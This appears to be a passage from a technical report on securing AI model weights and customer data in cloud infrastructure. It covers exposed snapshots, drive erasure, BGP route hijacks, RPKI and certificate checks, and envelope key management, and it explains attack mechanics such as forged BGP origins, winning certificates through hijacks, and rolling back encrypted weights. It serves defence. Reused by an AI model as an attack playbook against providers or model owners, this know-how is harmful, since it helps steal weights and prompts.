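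Sometimes the owner makes the snapshot public, and anyone with an account can copy it. Duo's *Beyond S3* counted 116,386 public EBS snapshots from 3,213 accounts, but did not try to separate mistakes from deliberate publication. *Publicly Exposed AWS Document DB Snapshots* (2024) shows how much sorting the results can reduce the count. A search for public snapshots of DocumentDB, an Amazon database service, returned 634 results. Only 52 were really from DocumentDB, 22 remained after removing those with default or test names, and 21 of these were empty. The last one held 3.5 TB from the Brazilian branch of the cinema chain Cinemark, including 8.4 million user records and 10.8 million payment records. The company ended the exposure on the day the findings appeared.

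Machine images, from which customers start new virtual machines, can expose secrets in the same way. Security Café's *AWS CloudQuarry* (2024) reports that a search of public images in every AWS region found more than 200 working AWS credentials. Such a credential might give access to the storage that holds a model's weights.

The Cinemark snapshot had been public for only a few days, so an occasional search could easily have missed it. Help Net Security's *ShutterGap* (2026) reports the security company Aryon's claim that customers expose 3,731,699 short-lived AWS resources a year, or about 10,200 a day, often for only minutes or hours. The figure includes more than disk snapshots, Aryon tested only a sample for private information, and the company has a commercial interest in the finding. But its advice to block public sharing in advance is sound, because a scanner that runs once a day can't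 reliably catch a ten-minute exposure.

AWS has a setting that blocks public sharing of EBS snapshots, but an account has to enable it in each region. The setting doesn't stop someone from sharing a snapshot with a specific account. Encryption helps more, because AWS doesn't allow encrypted snapshots to be public, and a recipient also needs permission to use the key. An operator can limit that permission to far fewer people than can create snapshots.

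### Attached volumes and returned drives

Engineers often repair a broken virtual machine by attaching its volume to a working one. A thief with the same permission can do this to gain administrator access to every file on the volume without logging in to the victim's guest. Detaching a volume from a running server causes an obvious failure, so a careful thief would attach a copy instead. Alerts on attachments and new snapshots in the control plane's logs are therefore useful for valuable volumes.

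Drives also leave the building when they fail. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the July draft of the US government's guidance on erasing storage, treats a drive returned under warranty as outside the organisation's control. A broken drive may not accept erase commands, so the provider has to encrypt the data beforehand or destroy the drive and forgo the refund.

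Overwriting a working flash drive can also leave data behind. Chandramouli and Hibbard describe a drive with 1,024 GB of flash, of which the user can access only 900 GB. The firmware uses the spare space to replace worn cells, and users can't direct ordinary writes to it. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against the old practice of overwriting a drive many times, and would reserve shredding for the least sensitive data because storage has become dense. Modern flash chips hold more than 1 GB per square millimetre, so even a small fragment could contain an adapter, though reading it would take a well-equipped laboratory.

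How much data someone can read from one drive depends on where the drive was used. If a cluster spreads three copies of a 1 TB model evenly over 1,000 drives, each drive has about 3 GB of it. A local NVMe drive might have the whole model.

### Which thief each kind of encryption stops

| Where encryption takes place | Thief with a drive | Next tenant | Thief with a snapshot | Host administrator |
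|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Host, with a key per volume | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped without permission to use the key | Not stopped |
| Guest | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped if the key is elsewhere | Stopped only while the guest is off |
| Application | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped if the key is elsewhere | Stopped only until the program decrypts the data |

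A self-encrypting drive protects its data from someone who unplugs and steals it. Once the host has unlocked the drive, it decrypts every block the host requests, whether the request comes from the storage service or an attacker. Even the protection against theft depends on how the manufacturer implements the encryption. In 2018, researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands showed that several popular consumer drives did not tie the password to the data key, so someone holding the drive could get around the encryption.

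Encryption on the host gives each volume its own key, so a previous customer's blocks look like random bytes to the next customer. Storage staff who can't use the keys also see only encrypted data. Encryption inside the guest keeps the key out of the host's software, but the hypervisor can still read it from an ordinary guest's memory.

Application encryption works on individual files, so it can protect a weight file in object storage, in backups and from other users of the same guest until the program loads it. A model's owner gains most by adding it to the provider's encryption, because it protects the weights wherever the storage system copies them. It doesn't protect swap or logs, which also need guest encryption.

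### Encryption that can't detect a change

Most disk encryption uses AES in a mode called XTS. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time. Used alone, it would turn identical pieces of data into identical encrypted pieces, which would reveal patterns. XTS prevents this with a mask, T, calculated from a second key and the position of the piece on the disk. If P is the original piece, C the encrypted one, E the AES operation and ⊕ the XOR operation described earlier, then:

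C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

The ciphertext is exactly as long as the plaintext. This suits disks, whose blocks have a fixed size with no room for a checksum, but it leaves the software nothing to check the data against, so any 16 bytes will decrypt without an error.

An attacker who controls the storage cluster but has no key can still flip one bit of an encrypted weight file. The 16-byte block containing that bit then decrypts to random values, and the rest of the file is unaffected. If the weights are in bfloat16, a common two-byte format, this replaces eight of them. Most weights are far smaller than 1, but about half of all random bfloat16 values have a magnitude of at least 1 and the largest are around 10^38, so a single large value could make the model useless.

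Planting a chosen backdoor this way is much harder because the attacker can't control the new values. But the attacker can save encrypted data and later write it back to the same location, where it will decrypt correctly. That could restore an older model that lacked a safety fix.

Detecting these changes requires a separate check. The Linux feature dm-verity does this for read-only volumes with a tree of hashes. It hashes each 4,096-byte block into 32 bytes, packs 128 hashes into a new block, and hashes those blocks in turn until only one hash remains. For 1 TB of weights:

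1. The data fills about 244 million blocks.
2. Their hashes fill 1,907,349 blocks.
3. The hashes of those fill 14,902 blocks, then 117, then one.
4. The hash of that last block is the root hash.

The tree takes 7.9 GB, 0.8% of the size of the weights. Whenever the guest reads a block, the kernel checks it against the tree and returns an error if it doesn't match. An attacker could change a weight undetected only by also changing the root hash, so the guest has to get that 32-byte hash from somewhere the attacker can't alter.

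Finished weights never change, so they suit dm-verity. Checkpoints are new files, so the training software can instead hash and sign each one when saving it, then check the signature before resuming. An old model's signature remains valid, so the loader must also check that it has the intended version. Neither method stops someone who controls an ordinary host from changing the weights in memory after the check.

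### Erasing data by destroying its key

A provider that has encrypted a volume can erase the data by destroying the key. Overwriting a 30 TB drive at 2 GB per second takes over four hours, while Chandramouli and Hibbard say that destroying a key typically takes a fraction of a second. They add that destroying the key may be the only workable method for cloud volumes, because the customer can't reach the physical drives.

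Under their draft's conditions, the encryption must have been on before any sensitive data reached the drive, since turning it on later may leave old unencrypted copies. The organisation must also know where the keys are and eliminate every copy of the data key, or the wrapping key that protects those copies.

For example, suppose a volume has 30 nightly snapshots, each stored with its own wrapped copy of the data key. Erasing the copy on the live volume leaves 30 working copies. Destroying the wrapping key disables all 31, along with any other volumes that depend on it. This method still fails if a backup contains the wrapping key or an old memory dump contains the data key. Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore advise against relying on it for data with backed-up or escrowed keys (keys left with a third party), unless the organisation is confident about how those copies were kept.

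The final version, NIST SP 800-88 Revision 2, came out in September 2025. NIST's release notice, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), lists further guidance on which keys an organisation may destroy for this purpose, how to erase them, and when it may use keys managed outside the device. Revision 2 recommends that organisations run a continuing erasure programme and consider how far they can trust a manufacturer's erase function. For other techniques, it refers them to the IEEE 2883 standard, US National Security Agency specifications or another standard they have approved. *Storage Security Shake Up*, from the storage industry association SNIA, lists a companion to IEEE 2883 for cloud and virtual storage as under development.

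A customer who encrypts data inside the guest from the first write, and keeps the key elsewhere, can make the provider's snapshots and backups unreadable by destroying the key, without the provider's help. The customer still can't prove that nobody copied the key from the guest's memory while the machine was running.

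## Route hijacking: diverting traffic to and from a model host

Route hijacking, unlike dumping a host's memory or copying its disk, requires no access to the provider's machines or storage. The attacker gets other networks to send them traffic meant for someone else, such as prompts on their way to a model host or the host's own requests for software updates. The hijack itself gives the attacker only this traffic, most of which is encrypted, and not the contents of the host's disk or memory.

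### Why the more specific range wins

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, each with its own number. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. A network that accepts an announcement adds its own number before passing it on, so every route lists the networks leading back to the origin, the network where it began.

Each announcement covers a range of addresses, such as 198.18.0.0/23. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, and the number after the slash is how many of them are fixed. A /23 leaves nine bits free, so it contains 2^9 = 512 addresses. A /24 contains 256.

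Suppose a provider announces 198.18.0.0/23 for its model service, and an attacker announces 198.18.1.0/24.

| Destination | Routes that cover it | Where traffic goes |
|---|---|---|
| 198.18.0.0 to 198.18.0.255 | The provider's /23 | The provider |
| 198.18.1.0 to 198.18.1.255 | The provider's /23 and the attacker's /24 | The attacker |

When two ranges cover the same address, a router uses the more specific one, regardless of path length. The attacker therefore receives traffic for the second half of the range from every network that accepts the /24, even networks directly connected to the provider. If the attacker announced the same /23 instead, each network would choose between the two routes by its own preferences and then by path length, and the attacker would receive traffic from only part of the internet.

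Most networks ignore announcements of ranges smaller than a /24. If a provider announces its two /24s separately, an attacker therefore can't divert its traffic on those networks by announcing a smaller range. This doesn't scale well, because a /16 contains 256 /24s and routers worldwide would have to store each one.

BGP has no built-in way to check that a network holds the addresses it announces (Cloudflare, 2023). To exploit this, an attacker needs control of a router that exchanges BGP routes and a neighbouring network that fails to filter out the false route. That is harder to get than an ordinary cloud account.

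### What the attacker gets at each stage

Most services use TLS, which encrypts a connection and checks the server's certificate, a signed statement that links a name to the server's key. An attacker without a valid certificate can't get a customer's program to send its prompt.

| What the attacker has | What it yields |
|---|---|
| Diverted traffic | An outage; who tried to connect and when, and usually the name of the service |
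| Also a valid certificate, or users who ignore warnings | Prompts and API keys, and the chance to send false replies |
| Also a connection to the real service | Real replies |
| Control of a download server's traffic, and a host that doesn't verify files | Altered weights or software on the host |

An API key is a password that a customer's program sends with each request. An attacker who captures the key can forward each prompt to the provider's unaffected addresses and return the real answer, so the customer may not notice. In the earlier example of a service that handles a million exchanges a day, a two-hour hijack of half the addresses would capture about 42,000 prompts, or 500 MB. The keys would keep working after the hijack ended, until the customers replaced them.

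Traffic without TLS is unprotected once an attacker diverts it. *1,600 Bitcoin Mining Sites Were Hijacked Without Hacking a Single Miner* (In Bitcoin We Trust, 2026) describes 24 attacks in November 2026 on mining machines that used an unencrypted protocol. The machines kept computing, but the attackers submitted the results through their own accounts. Some of the attacks lasted only six minutes.

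### How a hijack can win a certificate

Certificate authorities issue certificates, and before doing so they check that the applicant controls the name. The check itself travels over the internet:

1. The attacker diverts the addresses of the service's server and requests a certificate for its name.
2. The authority gives the attacker a random value to publish at that name.
3. The authority tries to fetch the value. Its request follows the false route to the attacker's server, which returns the value.
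4. The authority signs a certificate for the attacker's key.

This request often uses unencrypted HTTP, because a new site may not have a certificate yet. Birge-Lee, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Bamboozling certificate authorities with BGP*, demonstrated the attack against leading certificate authorities, using their own domains to avoid harming anyone. After studying 1.8 million certificates, they concluded that an attacker could obtain a false one for the vast majority of domains. They proposed that authorities check from several places at once and delay issuing a certificate when a route looks suspicious.

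The certificate remains valid after the routes return to normal. The owner should have it revoked, or the attacker can use it in a second hijack.

### Three cryptocurrency thefts

| Incident | Duration | Method | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Route 53, April 2018 | About two hours | False DNS answers led to a copy of a wallet site, without a valid certificate | About $150,000 |
| KLAYswap, February 2022 | About two hours | A valid certificate and an altered script from a supplier's site | About $1.9 million |
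| Celer Bridge, August 2022 | About three hours, with gaps | A forged origin and an impostor site that redirected payments | $235,000 |

All three were thefts of cryptocurrency, not attacks on AI services. Cryptocurrency is a good target for a short hijack because the thief can move the money within minutes and nobody can reverse the payment.

Route 53 is Amazon's DNS service, which translates names into addresses. Internet Society (2018) data show the same pattern as the example above, with false /24 routes taking precedence over Amazon's /23s. The attackers' server answered queries for MyEtherWallet, an online wallet, but ThousandEyes found that it silently dropped all others, which caused an outage for other Route 53 customers. The attackers stole $150,000 in cryptocurrency (Virus Bulletin, *$150k in cryptocurrency stolen through combined BGP-DNS hijack*, 2018). According to *What can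 be learned from BGP hijacks targeting cryptocurrency services?* (2022) from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, victims had to click past a certificate warning. Programs that call a model's API can't click past a warning by mistake, but developers sometimes turn off certificate checking.

The attackers who stole from the South Korean exchange KLAYswap diverted traffic for a site run by Kakao, a messaging company whose script KLAYswap's pages loaded. They never touched KLAYswap's own servers. Princeton CITP's *Attackers exploit fundamental flaw in the web's security to steal $2 million* explains that they first used the hijack to get a certificate from the authority ZeroSSL, then served a malicious script over a connection that looked secure. Internet Society's *KlaySwap* puts the loss at 2.2 billion won. A model host that loads code or weights from someone else's server depends on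 the routes to that server in the same way.

Celer Bridge, which moves cryptocurrency between blockchains, used Amazon servers. Coinbase's *Celer Bridge incident analysis* (2022) counted 32 victims, one of whom lost $156,000. Amazon did not begin announcing the hijacked /24, a block of 256 addresses, itself until an hour after the last hijack ended, according to Kentik, a network monitoring company.

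### From a false route to root on the host

An attack in August 2026 came much closer to the machines that run models. It targeted Virtualizor, a control panel made by Softaculous that hosting providers use to create and manage virtual machines. Softaculous' *Security Incident* (2026) reports that a network called NexonHost began announcing a /24 that contained the company's update server. The addresses belonged to the German provider Hetzner, which announced only the surrounding /16.

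While the false route was active, it typically reached about 72% of the 368 monitoring points that Softaculous consulted. The attacker obtained a valid certificate from Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, and served a malicious update. Virtualizor did not check signatures on its updates, so some servers installed the malicious one.

Softaculous believes that only a handful of servers received the malicious update, but it can't list them because their requests went to the attacker. Хакер's *BGP-атака позволила распространить вредоносные обновления Virtualizor* (2026) reports that one hosting company, AlbaHost, found signs of compromise on five of the 34 hypervisors it checked. The malicious code ran as root and installed a key that let the attackers log in. From there they could read ordinary guests' memory, so a hijack can expose model weights through an update.

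Hetzner took about 12 hours to respond. When it announced the /24 itself, the diversion stopped within minutes. It withdrew that announcement in the afternoon, and the hijack resumed in the evening for another ten hours. A provider should keep its own announcement in place until the attacker's network has lost its connections or its access.

### Signed origins and the maximum length

The main defence is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The holder of an address range publishes a signed record of which network may originate it and the longest prefix that network may announce. Other networks compare each route with these records and can reject any that conflict, a practice called origin validation.

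In the example, suppose the provider's network is number 64500 and the attacker's is 64510. If the attacker announces the /24 with 64510 as the origin, the route is invalid. But the attacker can write the path as "64510 64500", as if the route had started at the provider and passed through the attacker's network. Origin validation checks only the last number in the path, so whether this route is valid depends on the maximum length.

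| Attacker's announcement | Record allows up to /24 | Record allows only /23 |
|---|---|---|
| 198.18.1.0/24 with its own number as origin | Invalid | Invalid |
| 198.18.1.0/24 with a forged origin | Valid, and beats the /23 | Invalid |
| 198.18.0.0/23 with a forged origin | Valid, but competes with the real route | Valid, but competes with the real route |

The Virtualizor hijack is an example of the case in the table's second row. Madory (2026), in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, explains that Hetzner's record allowed anything from a /16 to a /24, so the forged route passed validation. Amazon's records were similarly loose at the time of the Celer Bridge theft, and Amazon has since made them match its routes exactly. In RIPE's *RTBH and RPKI* (2026), a discussion among network operators, Bryton Herdes of Cloudflare said a record limited to the /16 would have made the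 hijack much less effective, because the attacker's route would have had to compete with the real one on path length.

A loose record lets the provider announce a /24 in an emergency, as Hetzner did, without first publishing a new record and waiting for other networks to fetch it. For most model hosts this still seems a bad trade, because the same setting made Hetzner's emergency worse. Madory cites the internet engineering standard RFC 9319, which advises against using the maximum-length setting except in certain circumstances. Leaving the setting blank limits the record to the exact range.

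IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* reports that the share of routes with valid RPKI records rose from 54% to 70% in a year. Measured by IPv4 addresses, the share was 65.0% on 28 September 2026, up from 53.1%, and China accounted for more than half of the gain. Networks also act on the records. A typical valid route is visible from about 596 of IPinfo's monitoring points, but a typical invalid one is visible from only two. CNews' *Curator зафиксировал аномальный рост числа глобальных BGP-инцидентов* (2026) reports that the security company Curator counted 38.2% fewer networks committing hijacks in the third quarter than a year earlier.

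These coverage figures don't measure how strict the records are, and Hetzner's addresses had a record too. RPKI also depends on the security of the address holder's registry account. In January 2024, someone used a stolen password to change Orange España's records, which took much of its network offline for about three hours.

### Checking the path as well

Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) addresses forged origins. A network publishes a signed list of its upstream networks, the ones it pays to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. If network 64500 lists only 64501, a network that receives the path "64510 64500" from its customer 64510 can reject the route because 64510 isn't on the list. If Hetzner had published a list and the first network to carry NexonHost's route had checked it, that network could have stopped the August hijack at the start.

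An attacker can respond by adding a genuine upstream network to the path, as in "64510 64501 64500". The longer path attracts less traffic where the ranges are equally specific, but it may pass the check. Herdes, Walters and Zhang (2026), in *Enforcing the First AS in BGP AS_PATHs*, describe hijacks from April 2026 in which the attacker apparently left its own number out of the path. They recommend that a network reject any route whose path doesn't begin with the number of the neighbour that sent it. This check is already part of BGP, but some networks don't enforce it.

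Few networks use ASPA yet. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) counts 556 networks with a published list at the end of 2025, up from 87 a year earlier. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) puts the share of networks with a list at 2.54% in July 2026, when the specification was still a draft. A provider can publish its list now but gains little until the large carriers check it.

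Until then, providers need to watch for false routes. Madory argues that a new /24 reaching nearly the whole internet through one little-known hosting company should have triggered an alarm at Hetzner. Monitoring has to cover many networks because partial use of origin validation can hide a hijack, according to research cited by IPinfo. A network that rejects the false route will have normal-looking routing tables, but a neighbour that accepted the route may still divert the traffic further along.

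### Certificate checks from several locations

Certificate authorities must now run checks from several places, as Birge-Lee and colleagues proposed. The CA/Browser Forum (2024), where browser makers and certificate authorities agree on rules, voted on the requirement. According to SwissSign, a certificate authority, the rule has required at least two remote locations, at least 500 km apart, since 15 September 2025, and the minimum rises to five by December 2026.

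The benefit depends on how far the false route spreads. Suppose an authority needs agreement from its main location and at least four of five remote ones, and the hijack captures each location independently with probability p. The chance of a false certificate is then:

p × (p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p))

An attacker who competes with a real route of the same length and wins 30% of networks has about a 0.9% chance of passing the certificate check. At the 72% that Softaculous measured, the chance is 41% per attempt, and the rules don't limit the number of attempts. These figures are rough because real checking locations are not independent, but they help explain how Let's Encrypt came to issue the certificate even though it checks from several places. Strict RPKI records protect the check by keeping the attacker's share of networks small.

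Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?* that attackers can also target the DNS servers involved in the check. An attacker who hijacks the routes to those servers can answer with a false address without diverting the model service's own routes. Service owners can also watch the public logs in which certificate authorities record new certificates. An unexpected entry may be the first sign of a hijack, though it appears only after the attacker has the certificate.

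### Connections and files that don't depend on the route

With mutual TLS, the customer's program and the server each present a certificate. This alone doesn't keep prompts secret, because an impostor with a valid server certificate can accept any customer and read the customer's prompts. But the customer's program signs a record of the connection, including the server's certificate, so the impostor can't reuse the signature to log in to the real service. If the service requires such a signature along with the API key, an attacker can't log in with a stolen key alone.

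The customer's program can also keep the prompt from the impostor by accepting only certificates from a private authority run by the provider. That authority issues certificates only to machines the provider already knows, so an attacker can't get one by diverting a public authority's check. This is practical between an operator's own gateways and hosts, and for large customers, but not for a public website, where visitors' browsers trust the public authorities. Attested connections, which link the server's key to a signed hardware report, offer similar protection.

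Signed model files protect downloads even when the connection's security fails. The publisher signs the file with a key kept off the download server, and the host checks it with a public key it already has. Publishing a hash on the download page is much weaker, because an attacker who diverts the site's traffic can replace both the file and the hash. Checking a signature takes seconds on a file that takes minutes to fetch, so a host has little reason to load weights or install updates without it. Softaculous now plans to sign all its packages.

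### Routes inside the cloud

Traffic between machines in the same cloud normally stays on the provider's network, where false route announcements on the internet can't divert it. A host that fetches weights from the provider's storage over a private connection is therefore much less exposed than one that downloads them from a public site.

Each tenant gets a virtual network with private addresses, and two tenants can use the same addresses. The sending host, or a separate network card like Amazon's Nitro, looks up the destination address together with the tenant's network number to find the right physical host. It then wraps the packet in another one addressed to that host.

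| Virtual network | Address the guest uses | Physical host |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant A | 10.0.0.5 | 172.16.4.9 |
| Tenant B | 10.0.0.5 | 172.16.7.2 |

This works much like the hypervisor's page tables. A's guest can write any destination into a packet, but the lookup covers only A's network. The guest can also run BGP software, but the provider's equipment normally ignores its announcements because the control plane fills in the table from its own records of where each machine runs. Customers who connect an office to the cloud over a private line can exchange BGP routes with the provider's gateway. The provider applies those routes only to that customer's virtual network, so a compromised office router endangers that customer but not other tenants.

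An attacker with stolen control-plane rights can divert traffic without forging a route announcement. They can edit the tenant's route table so that traffic to a gateway or storage service passes through a machine they control. TLS protects the contents as it does on the internet, so the attacker needs a certificate to read them.

Changing a DNS record is more dangerous. If the attacker points the service's public name at their own server, certificate authorities get the same false address from every location, and the check succeeds without a route hijack. RPKI doesn't help either, because the traffic correctly follows the route to the attacker's addresses. An operator should keep the right to edit DNS records separate from engineers' everyday permissions, and require a second person to approve changes to the names that customers and hosts rely on.

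## Key management for weights and customer data

A thief who copies an encrypted disk or snapshot still needs the key, or permission to use it.

Cloud providers usually protect keys with two systems. A key management service (KMS) controls who may use a key. A hardware security module (HSM) holds the key and encrypts or decrypts with it internally, so the key never has to leave the device. HSMs work well for small inputs but would take far too long to encrypt a terabyte of weights. Owners therefore use envelope encryption, in which an ordinary machine encrypts the weights with a data key and the HSM encrypts only the data key.

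### From the weights file to a running model

| Step | What happens | Readable in the machine's memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Generate | The machine with the finished weights gets a new 32-byte data key | Data key and weights |
| 2. Encrypt | The machine encrypts the weights with the data key | Data key and weights |
| 3. Wrap | The HSM encrypts the data key with a wrapping key | Data key and weights, until the machine erases them |
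| 4. Store | The encrypted weights and the wrapped data key go into storage | Neither |
| 5. Authorise | A starting host sends the wrapped data key to the KMS, which checks the host's identity and permissions | The host's credential |
| 6. Unwrap | The HSM decrypts the data key, and the KMS returns it over an encrypted connection | Data key |
| 7. Decrypt | The host decrypts the weights and loads them | Data key and weights |
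| 8. Serve | The model answers requests | Weights, and the data key if the host has not erased it |

At 5 GB per second, step 7 takes 200 seconds for a 1 TB model. The host can then erase the data key, but the weights stay readable in memory while the model runs. Erasing the key helps against slow leaks such as VMScape, which could expose a key but not a whole model, but it does nothing against an attacker who can copy all of the host's memory.

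Amazon tries to keep the data keys of disk volumes out of main memory. AWS's *Putting the pieces together* describes what happens when a customer attaches an encrypted volume. The control plane sends the KMS the wrapped data key and a public key specific to one server. If the customer has permission to use the wrapping key, the KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it again with the server's public key and sends it over TLS. Only the Nitro card in that server can decrypt the data key, and the card keeps the key in its own memory while the volume is in use. Another AWS page, which probably describes older machines, places the key in the hypervisor's memory. In both designs the guest reads decrypted weights from the volume, so the weights still end up in main memory.

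### Splitting a terabyte into 14,902 messages

AES-GCM, a common way to encrypt files, adds a tag of up to 16 bytes to each message. If anyone changes the encrypted data, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. XTS, a mode commonly used to encrypt disks, has no such check.

GCM encrypts each 16-byte block of data by combining it with a mask, which it makes by running AES on a nonce (a number used for only one message) followed by a 32-bit counter. Two of the counter's 2^32 values are unavailable for data, so one message can hold (2^32 − 2) × 16 bytes, which is 32 bytes short of 64 GiB. A proposed change to a cryptographic library, *cipher*, gives the same limit as 2^39 − 256 bits, taken from the GCM standard, Dworkin's *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (2007).

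A 1 TB model would fit in 15 messages of that size. Smaller ones are more practical, because the host shouldn't use any part of a message until it has checked the whole message against the tag. With chunks of 64 MiB, or 67,108,864 bytes:

1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 67,108,864 ≈ 14,901.2

The file therefore needs 14,902 messages, the last only partly full. A 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag for each message add about 417 kB in total.

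Ericsson's *Comments on NIST SP 800-38D* (2025) points out that the chance of a successful forgery grows with the message's length, so small chunks are also harder to forge. With a full 16-byte tag, the usual bound gives an attacker at most a 1 in 2^96 chance per attempt with a 64 GiB message and 1 in 2^106 with a 64 MiB one, both of which are negligible. NIST plans to drop tags shorter than 12 bytes from the standard and has proposed a wider version of GCM for larger amounts of data.

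Each message needs its own nonce. Suppose two messages, P₁ and P₂, share a key and a nonce. They then share a mask, M, and anyone can cancel it by XORing the encrypted versions:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ M) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ M) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

If AES-GCM encrypts two messages with the same key and nonce, someone who has one of the original messages can compute the other. Reuse can also let an attacker forge authentication tags. *AEAD Limits* (Günther, 2026) therefore allows only one use of each key and nonce pair in AES-GCM.

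Numbering the chunks from 1 to 14,902 gives each one a unique nonce if the data key is new. If engineers encrypt version 2 of a model with version 1's key and start numbering from 1 again, every nonce repeats, and a thief who has version 1 can work out version 2. Using a new data key for each version prevents this.

Unique nonces don't stop an attacker from reordering chunks. If the file stores each nonce beside its chunk, an attacker can swap chunks 5,000 and 5,001 along with their nonces. Both still decrypt correctly, and the model loads with some of its weights in the wrong places. GCM's tag can also authenticate data that isn't encrypted, so the owner can include the model's name, version, chunk number and total number of chunks. The host supplies the values it expects, and a chunk in the wrong position fails the check. The host can also use the total to detect chunks missing from the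 end.

### What it costs to change a key

To replace the wrapping key, the HSM unwraps the 32-byte data key and wraps it again with the new wrapping key, leaving the encrypted weights unchanged. To replace the data key, the owner has to decrypt and re-encrypt the whole terabyte of weights, then re-encrypt or delete every backup.

Re-encrypting one model's weights or rewrapping its data key takes minutes. But re-encrypting 500 training checkpoints of 14 TB each means processing 7,000 TB, which takes about eight days at 10 GB per second, while rewrapping their 500 data keys means processing only 16 kB.

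Replacing only the wrapping key protects less than re-encrypting the data under a new data key. It is useless if a thief already has the data key, or has the old wrapping key and an old copy of the wrapped data key from a backup. Automatic rotation in a cloud KMS often does even less, because the service uses a new wrapping key for new data but keeps the old one so that customers can still read existing files.

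The 2020 edition of NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* limits how long a key should be used. An owner should encrypt with a data key for only a day or a week if it encrypts large volumes of data quickly, and for up to two years if it encrypts less. The same limits apply to wrapping keys, depending on how many keys they wrap. The owner may keep decrypting with a key for three more years, so a model encrypted on the first day of a two-year key would need a new data key after five years.

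Barker and Barker (2025), who are revising the guidance, treat keys for stored data separately. Their draft, NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), limits a data key by the amount of data it encrypts, for example one file, and a wrapping key by the number of keys it wraps. The owner may keep decrypting for as long as the data is needed. This suits model weights better, because the damage from a stolen key depends mostly on what it opens. The 2020 edition remains in force until NIST finishes the draft, according to Encryption Consulting's *What Is Key Management and Why Does It Matter?*

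Changing keys more often isn't always safer. NIST warns that changing keys frequently by hand can increase the risk of exposing them, and that breaking into a system to get a key may take less effort than breaking the cipher. Owners also have to retire keys on schedule, which Microsoft failed to do with the signing key in the Storm-0558 intrusion.

### What one stolen key opens

Suppose a company serves four models in three regions to 200 customers, and stores prompt logs and a fine-tuned adapter for each customer in every region. If each combination has its own wrapping key, the company needs 4 × 3 = 12 keys for the base models and 200 × 3 × 2 = 1,200 for customers' data. A thief who can also get the encrypted files could then read the following:

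| What the thief has | What it opens |
|---|---|
| The data key for one file | That file and every copy made with the same key |
| The wrapping key for one customer's logs in one region | All of that customer's logs in that region |
| The wrapping key for one model in one region | The whole model |
| One wrapping key that the company uses for everything | All four models and all customers' data |
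| A credential that may use all 1,212 keys | The same, until the company cancels the credential |

Separate keys for each customer are well worth the cost. At an assumed $1 per key per month, all 1,212 keys would cost about $1,200 a month, and a stolen key would expose one customer instead of 200.

Dividing keys by region does less to protect the base models. The same weights are in all three regions, so a thief needs only the key from the region with the weakest security. Regional keys do limit the damage if someone disables one by mistake.

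Dividing keys by purpose lets the company separate permission to write data from permission to read it. A host has to encrypt new log entries but doesn't need to decrypt last month's, so the company can let hosts create new data keys for logs and let only the auditing system unwrap old ones. If the hosts change their log key every hour, a thief who reads it from memory can decrypt at most an hour of logs, or about 42,000 exchanges for a service that handles a million a day.

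### Who holds the wrapping key

| Arrangement | Where the wrapping key is | Who can use it | Who can revoke it | What fails in an outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed | The provider's HSMs | The provider's services, for the customer | The provider | New starts, until the provider repairs its KMS |
| Customer-managed | The provider's HSMs | Anyone the customer permits, including the provider's services | The customer, by disabling the key | The same |
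| Imported | The provider's HSMs, with the original at the customer's site | The same as customer-managed | The customer, also by deleting the provider's copy | The same; the original often can't decrypt the files without the provider's KMS |
| Held outside the cloud | The customer's own device | The customer's device, at the provider's request | The customer, by refusing requests | New starts, if the KMS, the connection or the device is down |

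These arrangements differ most in who can revoke a key. AWS's *Enable and disable keys* explains that customers can disable keys they manage but not those AWS manages for them. Imported keys can also have an expiry date. The key becomes unusable on that date, so forgetting to renew it can cause an outage.

Keeping the key outside the cloud gives the customer the most control but adds more parts that can fail. If a KMS works 99.99% of the time, it is down for about 53 minutes a year. If the customer's device and the connection to it each work 99.9% of the time, the KMS, device and connection all work at once 99.79% of the time, and downtime rises to about 18 hours a year.

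Running hosts can usually keep working during a KMS outage because they already have their data keys. But a host that restarts during the outage can't load its weights, so an outage does the most harm during a patch rollout, when the provider is restarting every host. The provider should check that the KMS is working before restarting each batch of hosts.

Some services stop much sooner. Camunda's *Key state behavior*, which covers a hosted service for automating business processes, describes storage operations that hang within seconds of losing access to the key. Backups can stay "in progress" indefinitely, and the management console may still show the system as healthy. A warning appears within about 15 minutes. Customers should test key revocation on a spare system before they have to do it in an emergency.

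A customer-managed key is probably the best choice for most model owners. A key held outside the cloud makes sense for an owner who wants to cut off the provider's access without its cooperation and can run the key device about as reliably as a cloud service.

### What the provider can still read

Even with a customer-managed key, the provider's own systems encrypt and decrypt the volume, so the customer has to give them permission to use the key. According to AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works*, Amazon EC2 obtains this permission when the customer attaches a volume.

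A dishonest provider could then get the weights by using the permission again to request another decryption, or by reading them decrypted from memory, which the hypervisor manages.

AWS says its Nitro system can use a customer's key only if the customer has recently authorised it, and that cryptography enforces this. This restriction should stop an employee who controls only one storage system from using the key without authorisation. But AWS also runs the systems that check the authorisation, so the customer still has to trust AWS as a whole. The restriction also doesn't stop someone from reading the weights in memory.

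Keeping the key outside the cloud doesn't exclude the provider either. The customer's device can refuse a request, but a dishonest operator's request may look exactly like one from a normal start. Once the device approves it, the provider's systems have the data key. To exclude the provider, the customer needs memory that the host can't read and a KMS that releases the key only after attestation.

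Customer-managed keys still let the customer block future starts without the provider's agreement, as long as the provider's KMS works as specified. The customer can also divide duties, so that an engineer who copies a snapshot can't decrypt it and the person who manages the key can't reach the storage.

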